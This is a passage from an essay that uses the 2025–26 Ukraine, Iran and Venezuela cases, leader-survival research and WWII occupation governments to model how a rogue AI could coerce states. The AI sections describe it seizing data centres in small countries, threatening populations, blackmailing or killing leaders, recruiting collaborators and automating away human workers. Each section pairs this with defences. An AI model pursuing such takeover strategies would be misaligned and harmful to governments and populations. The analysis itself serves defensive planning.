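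Trump gave Ukraine until 27 November to agree to the peace plan, according to the Polish research centre OSW (2025). The White House argued that the war had to end and that Ukraine would probably lose more land if the fighting continued. American officials also said Ukraine had got some of its positions into the plan and that it could still change. *The Unfinished Plan for Peace in Ukraine*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, noted that the draft gave NATO and Europe tasks they had not yet agreed to. Britain, France and Germany responded with a version that required no further loss of Ukrainian territory.

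The disputed part of Donetsk includes a line of four fortified cities about 50 kilometres long. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Importance of Ukraine's Fortress Belt* (2026) argues that the flatter, emptier country to the west would be much harder to defend. It estimated in April that, even on assumptions favourable to Russia, Russian forces would need until late 2027 or early 2028 to take the rest of the region. Medill reports that Robert Rose of West Point's Modern War Institute, speaking in a personal capacity, compared the cities to the Sudetenland's defences. But analysts quoted in Meduza's *The dealbreaker* (2025) doubt that the fortifications are a main reason for Russia's demand. They think Moscow wants a withdrawal because it would damage President Zelensky politically.

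The deadline passed without an agreement, and the terms under discussion have changed several times. Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026) described reports in October of a new American plan that combined a demilitarized zone in the Donbas, the eastern area that includes Donetsk, with EU membership. Ukraine was ready for a ceasefire along the front line but would not give up territory, while President Putin called the land historically Russian. According to Percival's *Zelensky says U.S. raised territory-for-NATO trade-off* (2026), the Americans asked in November whether Ukraine would leave the Donbas if it could join NATO. Zelensky said this was not yet a concrete proposal and that he would have to put any such offer to the public.

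American, Russian and Ukrainian officials met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, and the Europeans met the Americans and Ukrainians there separately. Russia still wanted the rest of Donetsk, as Zoria (2026) reported in *Day one in Abu Dhabi*. On 4 December Ukraine, five European countries, the EU and NATO asked Russia to agree on a date for talks that would include Europe (Prime Minister's Office, *E5/NATO/EU/Ukraine Statement on Today's Ukraine Peace and Security Consultation*, 2026). Russia's foreign minister had said a few days earlier that European representatives could come to Moscow but that Russia would not stop fighting during talks, according to the Chinese site 凤凰网's *欧洲集体表态* (2026). By 6 December Russia had not accepted the European format and the two sides had no date, as Nowakowsky (2026) reported in *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback'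 mechanism*. Russian forces had so far failed to break through in Donetsk but were still trying, according to Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026).

Whether the American proposals amount to a sacrifice deal depends on how freely Ukraine can refuse them. The 2025 deadline and Ukraine's need for foreign help resemble the pressure on Beneš and Thieu. But Ukraine has taken part in the talks, has refused to withdraw for more than a year and is still fighting. Its army still holds the disputed cities, so no outside power can hand them over. The 2025 plan would also have kept Russian troops out of the land Ukraine gave up, whereas the German army occupied the Sudetenland at once.

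### What an AI might ask for

A rogue AI could ask the great powers to let it hold territory, power plants or data centres in a small country. It might choose somewhere like Iceland, which has data centres, plentiful electricity and no army. The great powers would only have to promise not to interfere.

The AI could make the deal look like a compromise by asking for less than ownership. The 28-point plan for Ukraine would have restarted the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant under international supervision and split its electricity equally between Russia and Ukraine. The AI might likewise ask for half of a power station's output and leave the station in its owner's name.

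Conquered land usually takes time to add to a state's strength, but a working data centre could help an AI immediately. The great powers might accept that risk because they would know where the AI was and could bomb the site later. Accepting it would be a mistake if the AI had copies elsewhere or used the time to build defences. If the great powers would refuse to let the AI have the same data centre on their own soil because it would make the AI too dangerous, they have the same reason to refuse when the data centre is in Iceland.

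Governments might still agree if they were more afraid of one another. A government that saw the AI as one challenger among several could use Treisman's argument to justify giving the AI a small country and saving its own forces for a rival. However, the AI would need a promise from every power able to destroy the site, so a single refusal might be enough to protect the small country.

### How a small country could protect itself

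A small country's best protection may be the ability to destroy what the AI wants. In the Second World War, Switzerland prepared to blow up the Alpine rail tunnels that carried trade between Germany and Italy. Historians disagree about how much this helped deter an invasion, since Switzerland was also useful to Germany in other ways. Data centres are easier to ruin than land, and engineers could prepare to destroy them by hand, so that the AI couldn't prevent it by hacking.

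The risk of sabotage could also make the deal less attractive to the great powers. Suppose they would gain 4 if the AI received a working site and left them alone, but lose 2 if the owner wrecked the site and the AI blamed them. The deal is worthwhile only if the chance of sabotage is below two-thirds. The AI could respond by threatening to kill the country's people if they damaged anything, and a government might not dare to test that threat.

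A country can also make itself harder to abandon. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so the great powers would lose a great deal by giving it up, although an AI would want those factories too. A country without such an industry could host computers that other countries' banks, hospitals or armed forces depend on. Hosting foreign troops would give the governments that sent them a reason to object to abandoning it, and a formal guarantee might do the same.

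The smaller state's government could require a referendum before it gave up any territory or infrastructure. Foreign leaders would then gain less by pressuring one president in the middle of the night, as Germany did to Czechoslovakia's president in March 1939. But a referendum would take weeks, and an AI might demand an answer in hours.

The small country could also warn that it would make its own deal with the AI before others could give it away. This might frighten the great powers into protecting it, but if they didn't believe the warning, the country would have an incentive to follow through. Other coalition members might also make their own deals after seeing a partner sacrificed. Britain and France settled with Hitler at Munich without the Soviet Union, which made its own pact with him less than a year later.

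## Leaders whose own survival is at stake

A president, a monarch or a handful of ministers decides whether a country fights or settles, and the choice that protects them may harm everyone else. Some leaders keep fighting a lost war because peace would ruin them. Others might accept terrible terms for the country in return for their own safety. A rogue AI could exploit either weakness by dealing with a leader in private.

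### Gambling for resurrection

Economists used the phrase "gambling for resurrection" for the behaviour of failing banks. An insolvent bank does well out of a risky loan if the borrower repays, and its owners have nothing left to lose if the borrower defaults. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) applied the idea to war. It starts from the fact that a head of state knows much more about a foreign intervention than the voters do. Voters can't easily tell a mistaken war from an unlucky one, so they may remove any leader whose war ends badly, which discourages reckless wars. But a leader who is already losing, and expects to lose office anyway, has no reason to stop, because voters can't impose any further penalty if the war gets worse.

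Suppose a country is losing a war. On a scale where its position before the war was worth 100, a settlement would leave it with 60. If it fights on, it has a 25 per cent chance of getting everything back and a 75 per cent chance of ending up with 20, which averages 40, so the country should settle. But its leader has only a 10 per cent chance of surviving a settlement, because rivals at home would punish the loss, and a 25 per cent chance of surviving if the war continues. A leader who cares only about survival will therefore fight on.

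The enemy can change this by guaranteeing the leader's safety. If a guarded house abroad raises the chance of surviving a settlement to 80 per cent, the leader will sign, and the country will be better off too. But with the same guarantee, the leader would also betray the country by signing terms worth only 10 to it, which is 30 less than fighting on.

The promise doesn't have to be very reliable. If a leader has a 25 per cent chance of surviving the war, and an 80 per cent chance of surviving after signing when the enemy keeps its word but 10 per cent when it doesn't, signing is safer as long as the enemy is more than about 21 per cent likely to keep its word. A death threat can work without any promise. If the enemy cut the leader's chance of surviving the war to 5 per cent, a settlement would look safer even if it gave the leader only a 10 per cent chance.

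### Which leaders pay for losing

In *Fighting for Survival*, Goemans (2000) asked which governments have leaders in this position. He distinguished democracies and dictatorships from mixed regimes, which shut much of the population out of power but are not repressive enough to silence it. The table shows the fate his theory predicts for a leader who loses a war.

| Regime | After a moderate defeat | After a disastrous defeat |
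|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Loses office | Loses office, perhaps with further punishment |
| Dictatorship | Usually stays in power | Loses office and suffers exile, prison or death |
| Mixed regime | Loses office and suffers exile, prison or death | Loses office and suffers exile, prison or death |

The leader of a mixed regime has no more to fear from a disastrous defeat than from a modest one. Goemans found that wars last longer and kill more soldiers on both sides when a mixed regime is losing. In *War and Punishment* (2000), he tested the theory on Germany, Russia, Britain and France in the First World War. He argues that Germany's leaders raised their war aims as their prospects got worse, because only large gains could have satisfied the public without political reform. Leaders of such regimes had reason to fear defeat, since in 1918 the Kaiser fled to the Netherlands and the Bolsheviks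 shot the Tsar.

How leaders lose office matters at least as much as whether they lose it. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) reports that about 8 per cent of leaders who left office in a regular way, such as after an election, later suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80 per cent of those who left irregularly, usually in a coup. Part of this gap may exist because leaders with violent enemies are more likely to face coups.

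Later work made regime type less central. In 2010 Alexandre Debs and Goemans published a bargaining model in which leaders concede more to avoid war if its outcome has little effect on whether they stay in office and if losing office is safe. Democratic leaders usually meet both conditions better than autocrats do. In a 2011 book on more than 80 years of international conflict, Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans argue that leaders who expect to leave through elections have much to lose by starting a conflict, while those who fear a coup or a revolution have little to lose. Idi Amin of Uganda is an example of a leader with little to lose. When part of his army mutinied in 1978, he sent troops after the rebels into Tanzania, and Goemans notes that contemporaries saw the invasion mainly as a way to deal with his own soldiers.

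*The Decider's Dilemma* (Croco 2011) paid more attention to who was to blame for the war. Croco calls leaders culpable if they were in power when it began, or if they took over midway and had a political connection to a culpable predecessor. Domestic audiences are willing to punish culpable leaders who lose, and culpable leaders tend to get better results from their wars. Her data, described in *Understanding Leader Behavior*, cover 85 wars and 396 leaders. Leaders also choose wars they expect to win, which could produce the same pattern, though Croco allowed for the balance of forces and for whether a state had joined the war voluntarily. Prorok found that in civil wars between 1980 and 2010, culpable leaders made the fighting less likely to end and an extreme result more likely.

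Few leaders would be to blame for a rogue AI's attack in this sense, mainly those whose governments had built or licensed the AI and perhaps those who had publicly refused its first demands. These leaders would be the least likely to make a separate deal with the AI, but they might also reject a joint settlement that was better for everyone than fighting on. A leader who expects to be executed at home for a moderate loss has no selfish reason to fear a worse one, even if it kills millions of other people.

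### Exile as a way out

Exile used to make it safer for leaders to give up. Amin lost his war with Tanzania and ended up in a villa in Saudi Arabia. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines went to Hawaii, and Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti to the French Riviera. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, shows that this changed after 1998, when governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court and British police arrested Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet. Before then, leaders who had presided over mass atrocities went into exile about as often as others. Since then, they have been about six times less likely than others to do so.

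Rulers offered exile have good reason to hesitate. Charles Taylor of Liberia accepted asylum in Nigeria in 2003, but Nigeria handed him over three years later, and he is serving a 50-year sentence. Krcmaric named Bashar al-Assad of Syria among the rulers who preferred to cling to power, but Assad fled to Moscow in December 2024 as rebels were entering Damascus. Russia doesn't belong to the International Criminal Court.

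A rogue AI would answer to no court and have no extradition treaties. If it controlled somewhere safe, it might offer a brutal ruler a safer exile than most governments now can. Krcmaric thinks the threat of prosecution probably deters some atrocities even as it prolongs some wars, so governments that tried to match the AI's offer would lose some of that deterrence.

### The case that leaders would sell out their countries

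The argument for expecting private deals has five premises:

1. One person, or a very small group, can commit the state to what the AI wants.
2. The AI can reach that person privately, and can harm or protect them.
3. The leader believes the threat and the promise.
4. The leader puts personal survival ahead of the damage to the country.
5. The state keeps to the deal long enough for the AI to benefit, even if the leader falls.

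If all of this is true, the AI could get a country's data centres by guaranteeing one person's safety. Suppose each premise has a 70 per cent chance of being true for a given country, independently of the others. The chance that all five are true is about 17 per cent. But the AI can try many countries. If ten have suitable data centres, the chance that at least one of their leaders accepts such a deal is about 84 per cent. In reality the chances would not be independent, since leaders share many circumstances and watch one another, but the AI clearly benefits from being able to approach many leaders.

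Events in 2026 have made it more plausible that an attacker could reach a leader. The United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, and American forces seized Venezuela's president, although both men had elaborate protection. A rogue AI might have no aircraft or special forces, but it might take over a car, a drone or hospital equipment. Killing one person is much easier than building a weapon that could kill most of a population, so an AI might be able to threaten leaders long before it could threaten their countries. If it had read their private messages, it could use blackmail instead.

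The AI could make its threat credible by proving that it knew where a president had slept the night before, but its promise of safety would be as doubtful as its promises to states. During Chile's September 1973 coup, the plotters offered President Salvador Allende a flight out of the country. He refused, and died in the presidential palace. Radio recordings later revealed that Pinochet had joked about the plane crashing. Still, a frightened leader may accept poor odds, as the 21 per cent threshold shows.

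The premise about selfishness is the least certain. On a scale where the whole country's position before the war was worth 100, the deal that raises the leader's chance of survival from 25 to 80 per cent is worth 30 less to the country than fighting on. A leader who cares about both the country and their own survival will sign only if they value their own life at more than about 55. Nobody thinks in such numbers, but most leaders would have to be very selfish to accept this deal. They would accept much more readily if the harm to the country were smaller or uncertain, or if they could tell themselves that resistance was hopeless, as Vichy's leaders did in 1940.

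### Leaders who refused

On 10 April 1940, the day after Germany invaded Norway, the German envoy Curt Bräuer asked to see King Haakon VII alone. He demanded that the king end Norway's resistance and appoint the Norwegian Nazi Vidkun Quisling as prime minister. Haakon replied that he could decide nothing without his government. He then told his ministers that he would not appoint Quisling and would abdicate if they thought they had to accept the demands. They backed him, and the next day German aircraft bombed the village where they were staying.

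In February 2022, President Zelensky of Ukraine turned down an American offer to help him leave Kyiv, although Russian troops were approaching and he believed he was their first target. In June 2025, President Trump publicly called Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, an easy target and demanded unconditional surrender. Khamenei, who was 86, refused the next day. Iran accepted a ceasefire within a week, but on much milder terms than Trump had demanded.

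These cases disprove the claim that any leader will give in to a threat of death, but they can't show how many would, because leaders who refuse tend to say so and those who yield to a private threat have good reason to hide it. All three men also faced their enemy more or less in public, where giving in would have disgraced them. The better-documented surrenders usually involve threats to other people. President Hácha of Czechoslovakia, for example, signed his country's surrender in March 1939 after Göring threatened to bomb Prague.

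Leaders who are offered safety sometimes refuse because the terms aren't good enough. Reuters reported that in November 2025 Trump gave Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela a week to leave the country with his family. Its sources said that Maduro was willing to go if he got a full legal amnesty, an end to the case against him at the International Criminal Court and relief from sanctions for more than 100 officials, but that Trump rejected most of this. American forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026 and flew him to New York for trial. He might well have accepted less if he had known this would happen.

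### Iran and Venezuela without their leaders

Killing or seizing a leader helps a coercer only if the successor is easier to deal with. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied this in 2009 by comparing assassination attempts that succeeded with those that failed, since chance often determined the outcome. Of 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, 59 killed the leader. Killing an autocrat made a move to democracy more likely. The effect of assassinations on wars was less clear, as they seemed to intensify small conflicts but may have hastened the end of large ones.

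An American-Israeli airstrike killed Ali Khamenei at the start of the war in 2026. Iran did not surrender, and it closed the Strait of Hormuz within days. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him, reportedly after being wounded. Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei*, a news agency report from June, reports that he had not appeared in public but had issued a dozen written messages repeating his father's confrontational views.

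It was unclear at first how much power the new leader had. *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reported that a group of military, clerical and civilian figures was making the decisions. Trump claimed that the war had removed two sets of leaders and that the third was "very rational". *Who is in charge of Iran?* (Goat, 2026) described factions trying to exploit the power vacuum. The ceasefire in April and the interim deal in June gave Trump's view some support, but the deal collapsed in July. *Tehran Games* (Azizi, 2026), an opinion article, argues that by December Mojtaba was consolidating his power and hardliners close to him were rising.

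So Iran could still fight and negotiate after the killings. The killings may also have hardened its government, since they brought to power a man whose father the enemy had just killed. But the bombardment and then blockade that Iran was under for much of the year could have had the same effect, and Ali Khamenei had not been a moderate.

Venezuela's government behaved very differently. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, and most of the ruling group stayed in place. The day after the raid, Trump warned that she could fare worse than Maduro if she did not do what he considered right. Nederr's *Delcy Rodríguez cede a agenda de EEUU, pero se reserva condiciones* reported that by June she was giving way to the American agenda while keeping her own conditions on a political transition. She met Trump in New York in September, and Pulzo's *Trump y Delcy Rodríguez se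 reúnen en Nueva York* (2026) reported that they had agreed on American participation in Venezuela's oil industry.

In the interview behind TIME's *How Delcy Rodríguez Went From Maduro Loyalist to Trump Proxy* (2026), Rodríguez denied that she had ceded sovereignty to the United States (ABC Color, *Delcy Rodríguez insiste en que no ha cedido la soberanía de Venezuela*, 2026). The arrangement has suited her. More than eight months after Maduro's capture, there was still no election in sight (Rey Maté, *Sin elecciones a la vista*, 2026), and the US government thought the country was not ready for one. That fits the argument that leaders will trade national assets for their own position, but her choices may also have spared Venezuela a war it would have lost.

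Both successors came from inside the old leadership, so Croco's distinction doesn't explain why one gave way and the other did not. Iran could hurt its enemies through the strait, while Venezuela had nothing comparable. The United States also told Rodríguez fairly clearly that she could stay in office if she cooperated, while Iran's leaders had more reason to fear that their enemies wanted to destroy the whole system. Two cases aren't enough to show which difference mattered most, but fear alone can't explain the different outcomes, because both successors had just seen what could happen to them.

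A rogue AI could copy the Venezuelan approach by removing a leader and offering the deputy the job. It could even approach the deputy first. Rodríguez has had to answer questions about an alleged pact to hand over Maduro, and *Delcy Rodríguez habló de la captura de Maduro* (Aponte, 2026) reports that she denied knowing about the operation in advance. No public evidence so far proves the pact existed, but a similar suspicion alone would damage a government trying to resist an AI.

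### Making leaders harder to buy

Haakon's answer to Bräuer points to the simplest safeguard, which is to prevent any one person from making a deal alone. Suppose a concession to the AI needs the consent of five people, and each has a 60 per cent chance of giving in. If they decide independently, the chance that all five give in is only about 8 per cent. An AI that threatened all of them at once might have a better chance, especially if each knew that the others were wavering.

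Collective decisions can also help the AI. If the same five people must all approve an attack on its servers, a single refusal is enough to stop it, and the chance that at least one will refuse is about 99 per cent. A government should therefore require many people to approve a concession but allow a few to continue resisting. For example, it might authorise engineers in advance to cut power to a data centre, and require a vote of parliament to restore it. This would be a bad rule for nuclear weapons, where a single frightened or deceived officer could do far more harm by acting than by waiting.

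Private offers are most dangerous while they stay secret, so governments could require leaders and their deputies to report any contact from a rogue AI at once, and promise not to punish anyone who did. Goemans's figures suggest roughly how much the risk of exposure might deter leaders from accepting a deal. Suppose the AI can protect a leader from everything except anger at home, and that exposure always leads to an irregular removal, after which 80 per cent of leaders are punished. If exposure is 50 per cent likely, a leader who accepts has a 60 per cent chance of escaping punishment. A leader with a better chance than that under continued resistance should refuse. But a leader with only a 25 per cent chance under resistance should refuse only if exposure is more than 94 per cent likely.

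Disclosure rules would also give the AI a new way to attack honest leaders, since it could forge and leak records of a secret deal. A leader who had reported every contact from the beginning would be easier to believe. Investigators would still need time to check the evidence, and a government in a crisis might not wait for them.

A clear line of succession makes killing a leader less useful. Under Iran's constitution, a council of three takes over the supreme leader's duties until clerics choose a successor. The United States keeps one member of the cabinet away from events that bring its leaders together. But Venezuela had a lawful successor too, so a government must also consider whether the people in line would continue its policy. Keeping part of the line of succession secret would make it harder for the AI to approach potential successors in advance, though the public and the armed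 forces might then doubt an unfamiliar successor's authority.

A leader under personal threat could also step aside for a while. Under the 25th Amendment to the American constitution, a president can temporarily hand power to the vice-president by writing to the leaders of Congress, and George W. Bush did so twice during medical procedures. The AI might then threaten the replacement, but each handover would delay it and give more people a chance to learn of its demands.

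Other governments can compete with the AI's offer of protection. In the example of the losing war, a leader prefers an 80 per cent chance of survival under the AI's protection to 25 per cent in a country that fights on. If the coalition raised that 25 per cent to 85 by sheltering the leader and the leader's family, even a selfish leader would have no reason to sign. Britain did something similar in the Second World War, when it took in Haakon and the governments of several German-occupied countries. Shelter abroad would give less protection against an AI that could strike anywhere.

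## Governments that collaborate under occupation

A state that yields usually still has a government, which has to decide how much more to hand over. The German and Japanese occupations of the Second World War provide the fullest evidence of how such governments behave and whether their cooperation protects anyone.

### Collaboration and collaborationism

*Collaboration in Wartime France, 1940-1944* (Lemmes, 2008) defines collaboration as cooperation with an occupier that is at least partly voluntary and goes beyond finding a way to live alongside it. This definition covers a minister who offers the occupier the use of the police, but not a baker who sells bread to soldiers.

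In 1968, the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann distinguished two kinds of collaboration in wartime France. In state collaboration, a government works with the occupier because it thinks this serves the country's interests. In collaborationism, people work with the occupier because they share its beliefs and want it to win. Many others collaborated for private gain. Companies filled German orders, and some informers took a reward for each Jew they found in hiding.

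Lemmes warns that state collaboration and collaborationism were never clearly separate. In January 1943, for example, the French government created a paramilitary police force, the Milice, to help keep order, and put a committed fascist in charge. The distinction still helps predict who will change sides. A government that collaborates for reasons of state should reconsider once the occupier looks likely to lose. Collaborators who share the occupier's ideology may not. A few hundred French volunteers were still fighting for Hitler in Berlin in the last days of the war.

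### Four regimes

| Regime | Who governed | What they hoped for | What the occupier took | Room to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vichy France, 1940–44 | Marshal Pétain and his ministers | A favoured place in a German Europe, and authoritarian rule at home | Money, goods and workers | Considerable, though less after Germany occupied the whole country in November 1942 |
| Denmark, 1940–43 | The king and an elected coalition | To keep Danish courts, police and democracy | Food, airfields and a route to Norway | Considerable until August 1943 |
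| Norway, 1942–45 | Vidkun Quisling, under a German commissioner | An independent fascist Norway | Ports, metals, fish and the upkeep of a huge garrison | Very little |
| Wang Jingwei's China, 1940–45 | Wang, under Japanese supervision | Peace and a Japanese withdrawal | Bases, railways and raw materials | Little |

Quisling had conviction but few followers. He declared himself prime minister on the day of the invasion, and the Germans dropped him within a week because hardly anyone obeyed him. When they brought him back in 1942, they kept the real power for themselves. He tried to force Norway's teachers into a fascist organisation, but most refused, and he had to back down even though the police had arrested about a thousand of them.

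Wang Jingwei was a former Chinese prime minister who broke with Chiang Kai-shek's government in December 1938 because he thought China could not win the war against Japan. Japan let him set up a government in Nanjing in March 1940 but did not recognise it until November, because Japan still hoped for a deal with Chiang. Chiang's neutrality was worth more to Japan because he had an army in the field, while Wang had already left the resistance and had little else to offer. The treaty Wang signed allowed Japan to keep troops in China.

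Denmark's government had the most to bargain with, because it ran a working country that fed many Germans and that Germany could hold with few troops. It rejected a customs union with Germany, refused to pass anti-Jewish laws and held a free election in March 1943, in which the Danish Nazis won about 2 per cent of the vote. It also made large concessions, including interning Danish Communists in breach of its own constitution. In August 1943, after a wave of strikes and sabotage, Germany demanded the death penalty for saboteurs. The government refused and ceased to function, and the Germans imposed martial law.

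### Why France did not resist more

Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro (2018), in *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, ask why a country as nationalistic as France collaborated with Germany in 1940 when it could have fought on from its empire. They argue that nationalism cannot explain the choice, because both the collaborators and the resisters were nationalists. Right-wing nationalists expected Germany to win the war and used collaboration to suppress and persecute their opponents on the French Left, which gave those opponents a reason to resist.

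A rogue AI could offer a political party the same opportunity. The offer would be most tempting to a party that expected the AI to win anyway.

Pétain's prestige may also have made collaboration more respectable. He was famous for commanding the defence of Verdun in 1916, and the French army rotated most of its regiments through that battle. *Heroes and Villains* (Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues, 2023) treats this rotation as a natural experiment, because its timing had nothing to do with the politics of the towns the regiments came from. Of the 153 line regiments that fought at Verdun, 92 did so under Pétain's direct command. The researchers matched France's nearly 35,000 municipalities to regiments and to a French intelligence list of 95,314 people who had collaborated with the Nazis. Municipalities whose regiments had served under Pétain at Verdun had 7 to 9 per cent more collaborators per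 head than similar ones in the same department.

The two groups of municipalities had voted alike in 1914, but those linked to Pétain moved to the right between the wars. In an earlier version of the study, Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues (2020) found no similar effect from serving at Verdun just after Pétain's promotion, or from serving under him elsewhere.

French historians have challenged the data, and the statistician Andrew Gelman describes the dispute in a blog post, *Heroes and Villains* (2024). By 1916 the army had thoroughly mixed soldiers from different areas. In one group of young infantrymen recruited at Châteauroux who had died by the end of that year, only 10 per cent were in the town's regiment. The list of collaborators is also incomplete, with 9,403 names under the fascist French Popular Party, which had an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 members.

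Cagé and colleagues replied that the mixing of soldiers would make them underestimate the effect. Gelman points out that it also makes the effect harder to distinguish from other differences between regions. With only about 2.4 listed collaborators per municipality on average, a gap of 7 per cent could reflect who was listed rather than who collaborated. The study is therefore suggestive at best, and even if its estimate is correct, it leaves most collaboration unexplained. Still, a rogue AI would probably do better to recruit a national hero than someone like Quisling.

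### Did compliant governments protect their people?

At his trial in 1945, Pétain claimed to have used his power as a shield for the French people. The shield argument is that a compliant government saves its people from worse treatment under direct rule. Pétain's defenders said Germany had treated France mildly compared with Poland, Belgium or the Netherlands, but The Irish Catholic's *Judging Marshal Pétain* notes that any early advantages had disappeared by 1943. By the end of the occupation, more than 600,000 French workers had gone to Germany, most of them under compulsion.

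The fate of the Jews is the hardest test of the argument. The figures below for the Netherlands, Belgium and France come from Griffioen and Zeller, in *The Netherlands*. The Norwegian death rate comes from The Low Countries' *The Holocaust in Dutch Historiography* (2019), and the Danish figures from Kuper (2005).

| Country | Who governed at home | Jewish population | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
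| Netherlands | Civil servants, under a German civilian regime | 140,000 | 74% |
| Norway | Quisling, under a German commissioner | about 2,000 | about 40% |
| Belgium | Civil servants, under a German military regime | 66,000 | 38% |
| France | Vichy | 320,000 | 25% |
| Denmark | Its own elected government until August 1943 | 7,800 | 1.5% |

These figures appear to support the shield argument, because the two countries that kept their own governments lost the smallest shares. In *The Banality of Judgment*, the political scientist Ethan Hollander accepts that more Jews survived in countries that collaborated, but denies that most collaborators protected them for the right reasons.

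Vichy's conduct is evidence against the argument. In the early 1970s, as Jenkins recounts, the American historian Robert Paxton assembled exhaustive evidence that Vichy took part directly and willingly in persecuting and deporting Jews. Vichy passed its first law on the status of Jews in October 1940, long before the deportations began. Griffioen and Zeller find that French police arrested two-thirds of the Jews deported from France, while local police made only a quarter of the arrests in the Netherlands and a sixth in Belgium. Without French help, the Germans could not have deported so many people from France at first.

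*Anatomy of a historical falsification* (Joly, 2023) examines the claim that Vichy gave up foreign Jews to save French ones. On 2 July 1942 the head of the French police, René Bousquet, met German police chiefs in Paris. The Germans were still considering his request for more police autonomy, and they warned him that Hitler would be displeased if France obstructed the arrests. Bousquet agreed to have his men arrest as many foreign Jews as the Germans wanted, in both the occupied and unoccupied zones. Over the next four months, trains took 36,000 people from France to Auschwitz, almost half the total for the whole war. About 3,000 of the summer's victims were French citizens, mainly children born in Paris to foreign parents. The Germans had made clear that they were sparing other French Jews only temporarily.

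Vichy could sometimes refuse German demands. It stopped making mass arrests in autumn 1942, after French bishops protested. In August 1943 its prime minister, Pierre Laval, refused to strip thousands of Jews of their French citizenship so that Germany could deport them, and Germany did not retaliate. Joly argues that Vichy could have refused more easily in 1942, before it lost its unoccupied zone, its fleet and its empire. The historian Jean-Marc Berlière calls this naive, because Germany's military position had changed by 1943.

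Berlière is right that Germany was winning in July 1942 and losing a year later, but Germany relied on French industry and police in both years, and Vichy had already defied it on other matters. According to Reviews in History, Simon Kitson's research shows that French counter-intelligence arrested about 2,000 German spies between 1940 and 1942 and that several dozen were executed. Vichy could therefore probably have at least delayed the deportations. It didn't try very hard because it wanted to be rid of foreign Jews and expected Germany to win.

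### Why the survival rates are hard to compare

Germany decided which governments to keep based on its plans for each country. It pushed Poland's national authorities aside from the start, while in Western Europe it wanted cooperation and an orderly economy. The countries that kept their own governments were therefore often ones that Germany had planned to treat less harshly anyway, which makes those governments look more protective than they were.

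The Netherlands and Belgium both had a government in exile and civil servants who stayed in their posts, yet the death rate among Jews was almost twice as high in the Netherlands. Griffioen and Zeller attribute this mainly to the German police there, who had more control over deportations and relied heavily on deception. The police issued tens of thousands of temporary exemptions from deportation and then cancelled them one by one, which led many Jews to wait instead of hiding. In Belgium, the German police used open violence from the beginning, and the remaining Jews soon went into hiding.

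Geography mattered too. Good Authority, a political science website, lists the flat, crowded Dutch landscape and the lack of a border with a safe country among the usual explanations. But *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (2006) shows that survival also varied widely within the Netherlands, so conditions common to the whole country cannot fully explain it.

National averages also combine groups that fared very differently. By Joly's figures, about 40 per cent of foreign Jews in France died, compared with a little over 15 per cent of French Jews. In Belgium, where more than 90 per cent of Jews were immigrants or refugees, 38 per cent of all Jews died. Foreign Jews therefore did no better under Vichy than in Belgium, which had no government of its own at home. If Vichy protected any Jews, it protected only French citizens, who also had more friends and money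 to help them hide.

Denmark is the best evidence for the shield argument, because its government refused for three years to treat Jews differently and the Germans did not force it to. However, the rescue of Denmark's Jews took place in October 1943, after the government had stopped functioning. A German official leaked the date of the planned arrests, Sweden offered refuge, and tens of thousands of Danes helped 7,300 Jews get there. Norway also borders Sweden and had even fewer Jews to hide, but Quisling's police had helped arrest them a year earlier.

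Resistance sometimes protected people as well. In *Allies of the Weak*, Nalewajko (2025) finds that fewer Jews died in parts of France where the Resistance was present, mainly because its members used their clandestine skills to help them. To test whether the Resistance caused this difference, she uses the fact that places with more military deaths in the First World War later produced more resistance fighters. This method works only if those earlier deaths did not affect Jewish survival in some other way.

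### What an occupier needs from the people it conquers

Resistance rarely makes conquest unprofitable. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) studied occupations of industrial societies from the First World War to the Cold War and concluded that ruthless invaders can exploit such societies by repressing opposition and compelling people to collaborate. One of his cases is the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, which France and Belgium occupied in 1923 to collect unpaid reparations. The German government paid workers there not to work, but the payments helped destroy its currency, and the government gave up within nine months.

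These conquerors still relied on local people. In mid-1942 Germany had only about 3,000 police in France, while the French had roughly 100,000. A government that controls such a force can refuse some demands, as long as the occupier would lose more by replacing that government than by giving way.

Suppose an occupier gains 100 a year by working through a local government, but only 40 by ruling directly. If the government refuses a demand worth 10, the occupier still gets 90 and should leave the government in place. Now suppose the occupier is an AI, and robots have raised the value of direct rule to 95. After the same refusal, the AI would gain more by replacing the government and ruling directly.

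An AI that depended on human technicians and power workers would have to tolerate some refusals at first, but it could use that time to build their replacements. A collaborating government would therefore be wise to supply electricity and repairs for as long as possible while refusing to help build automated factories. The AI would probably insist on the factories because they would help it replace those workers. The government's bargaining position would probably worsen every month as the AI grew, unlike Vichy's, which improved as Germany began to lose the war.

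### Governments in exile

A conquered state can stay in a coalition if its leaders escape and keep governing from abroad. Eight of the governments that signed the Declaration by United Nations in January 1942 were in exile. They also brought resources to the alliance. Norway's government controlled about a thousand merchant ships, and the Dutch government still ruled the oil-rich East Indies until Japan conquered the colony that spring.

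*Initial Choices and Conditions*, a study by the historian Aviel Roshwald, describes guidelines that the Dutch government adopted in 1937 and 1938 in case of invasion. The monarch and ministers would go abroad, while senior civil servants stayed to run the country in the interests of the population. In 1940 the prime minister, Dirk Jan de Geer, lost his nerve and wanted to negotiate. By then he was in London, where Queen Wilhelmina and most of the cabinet overruled him, and she soon replaced him.

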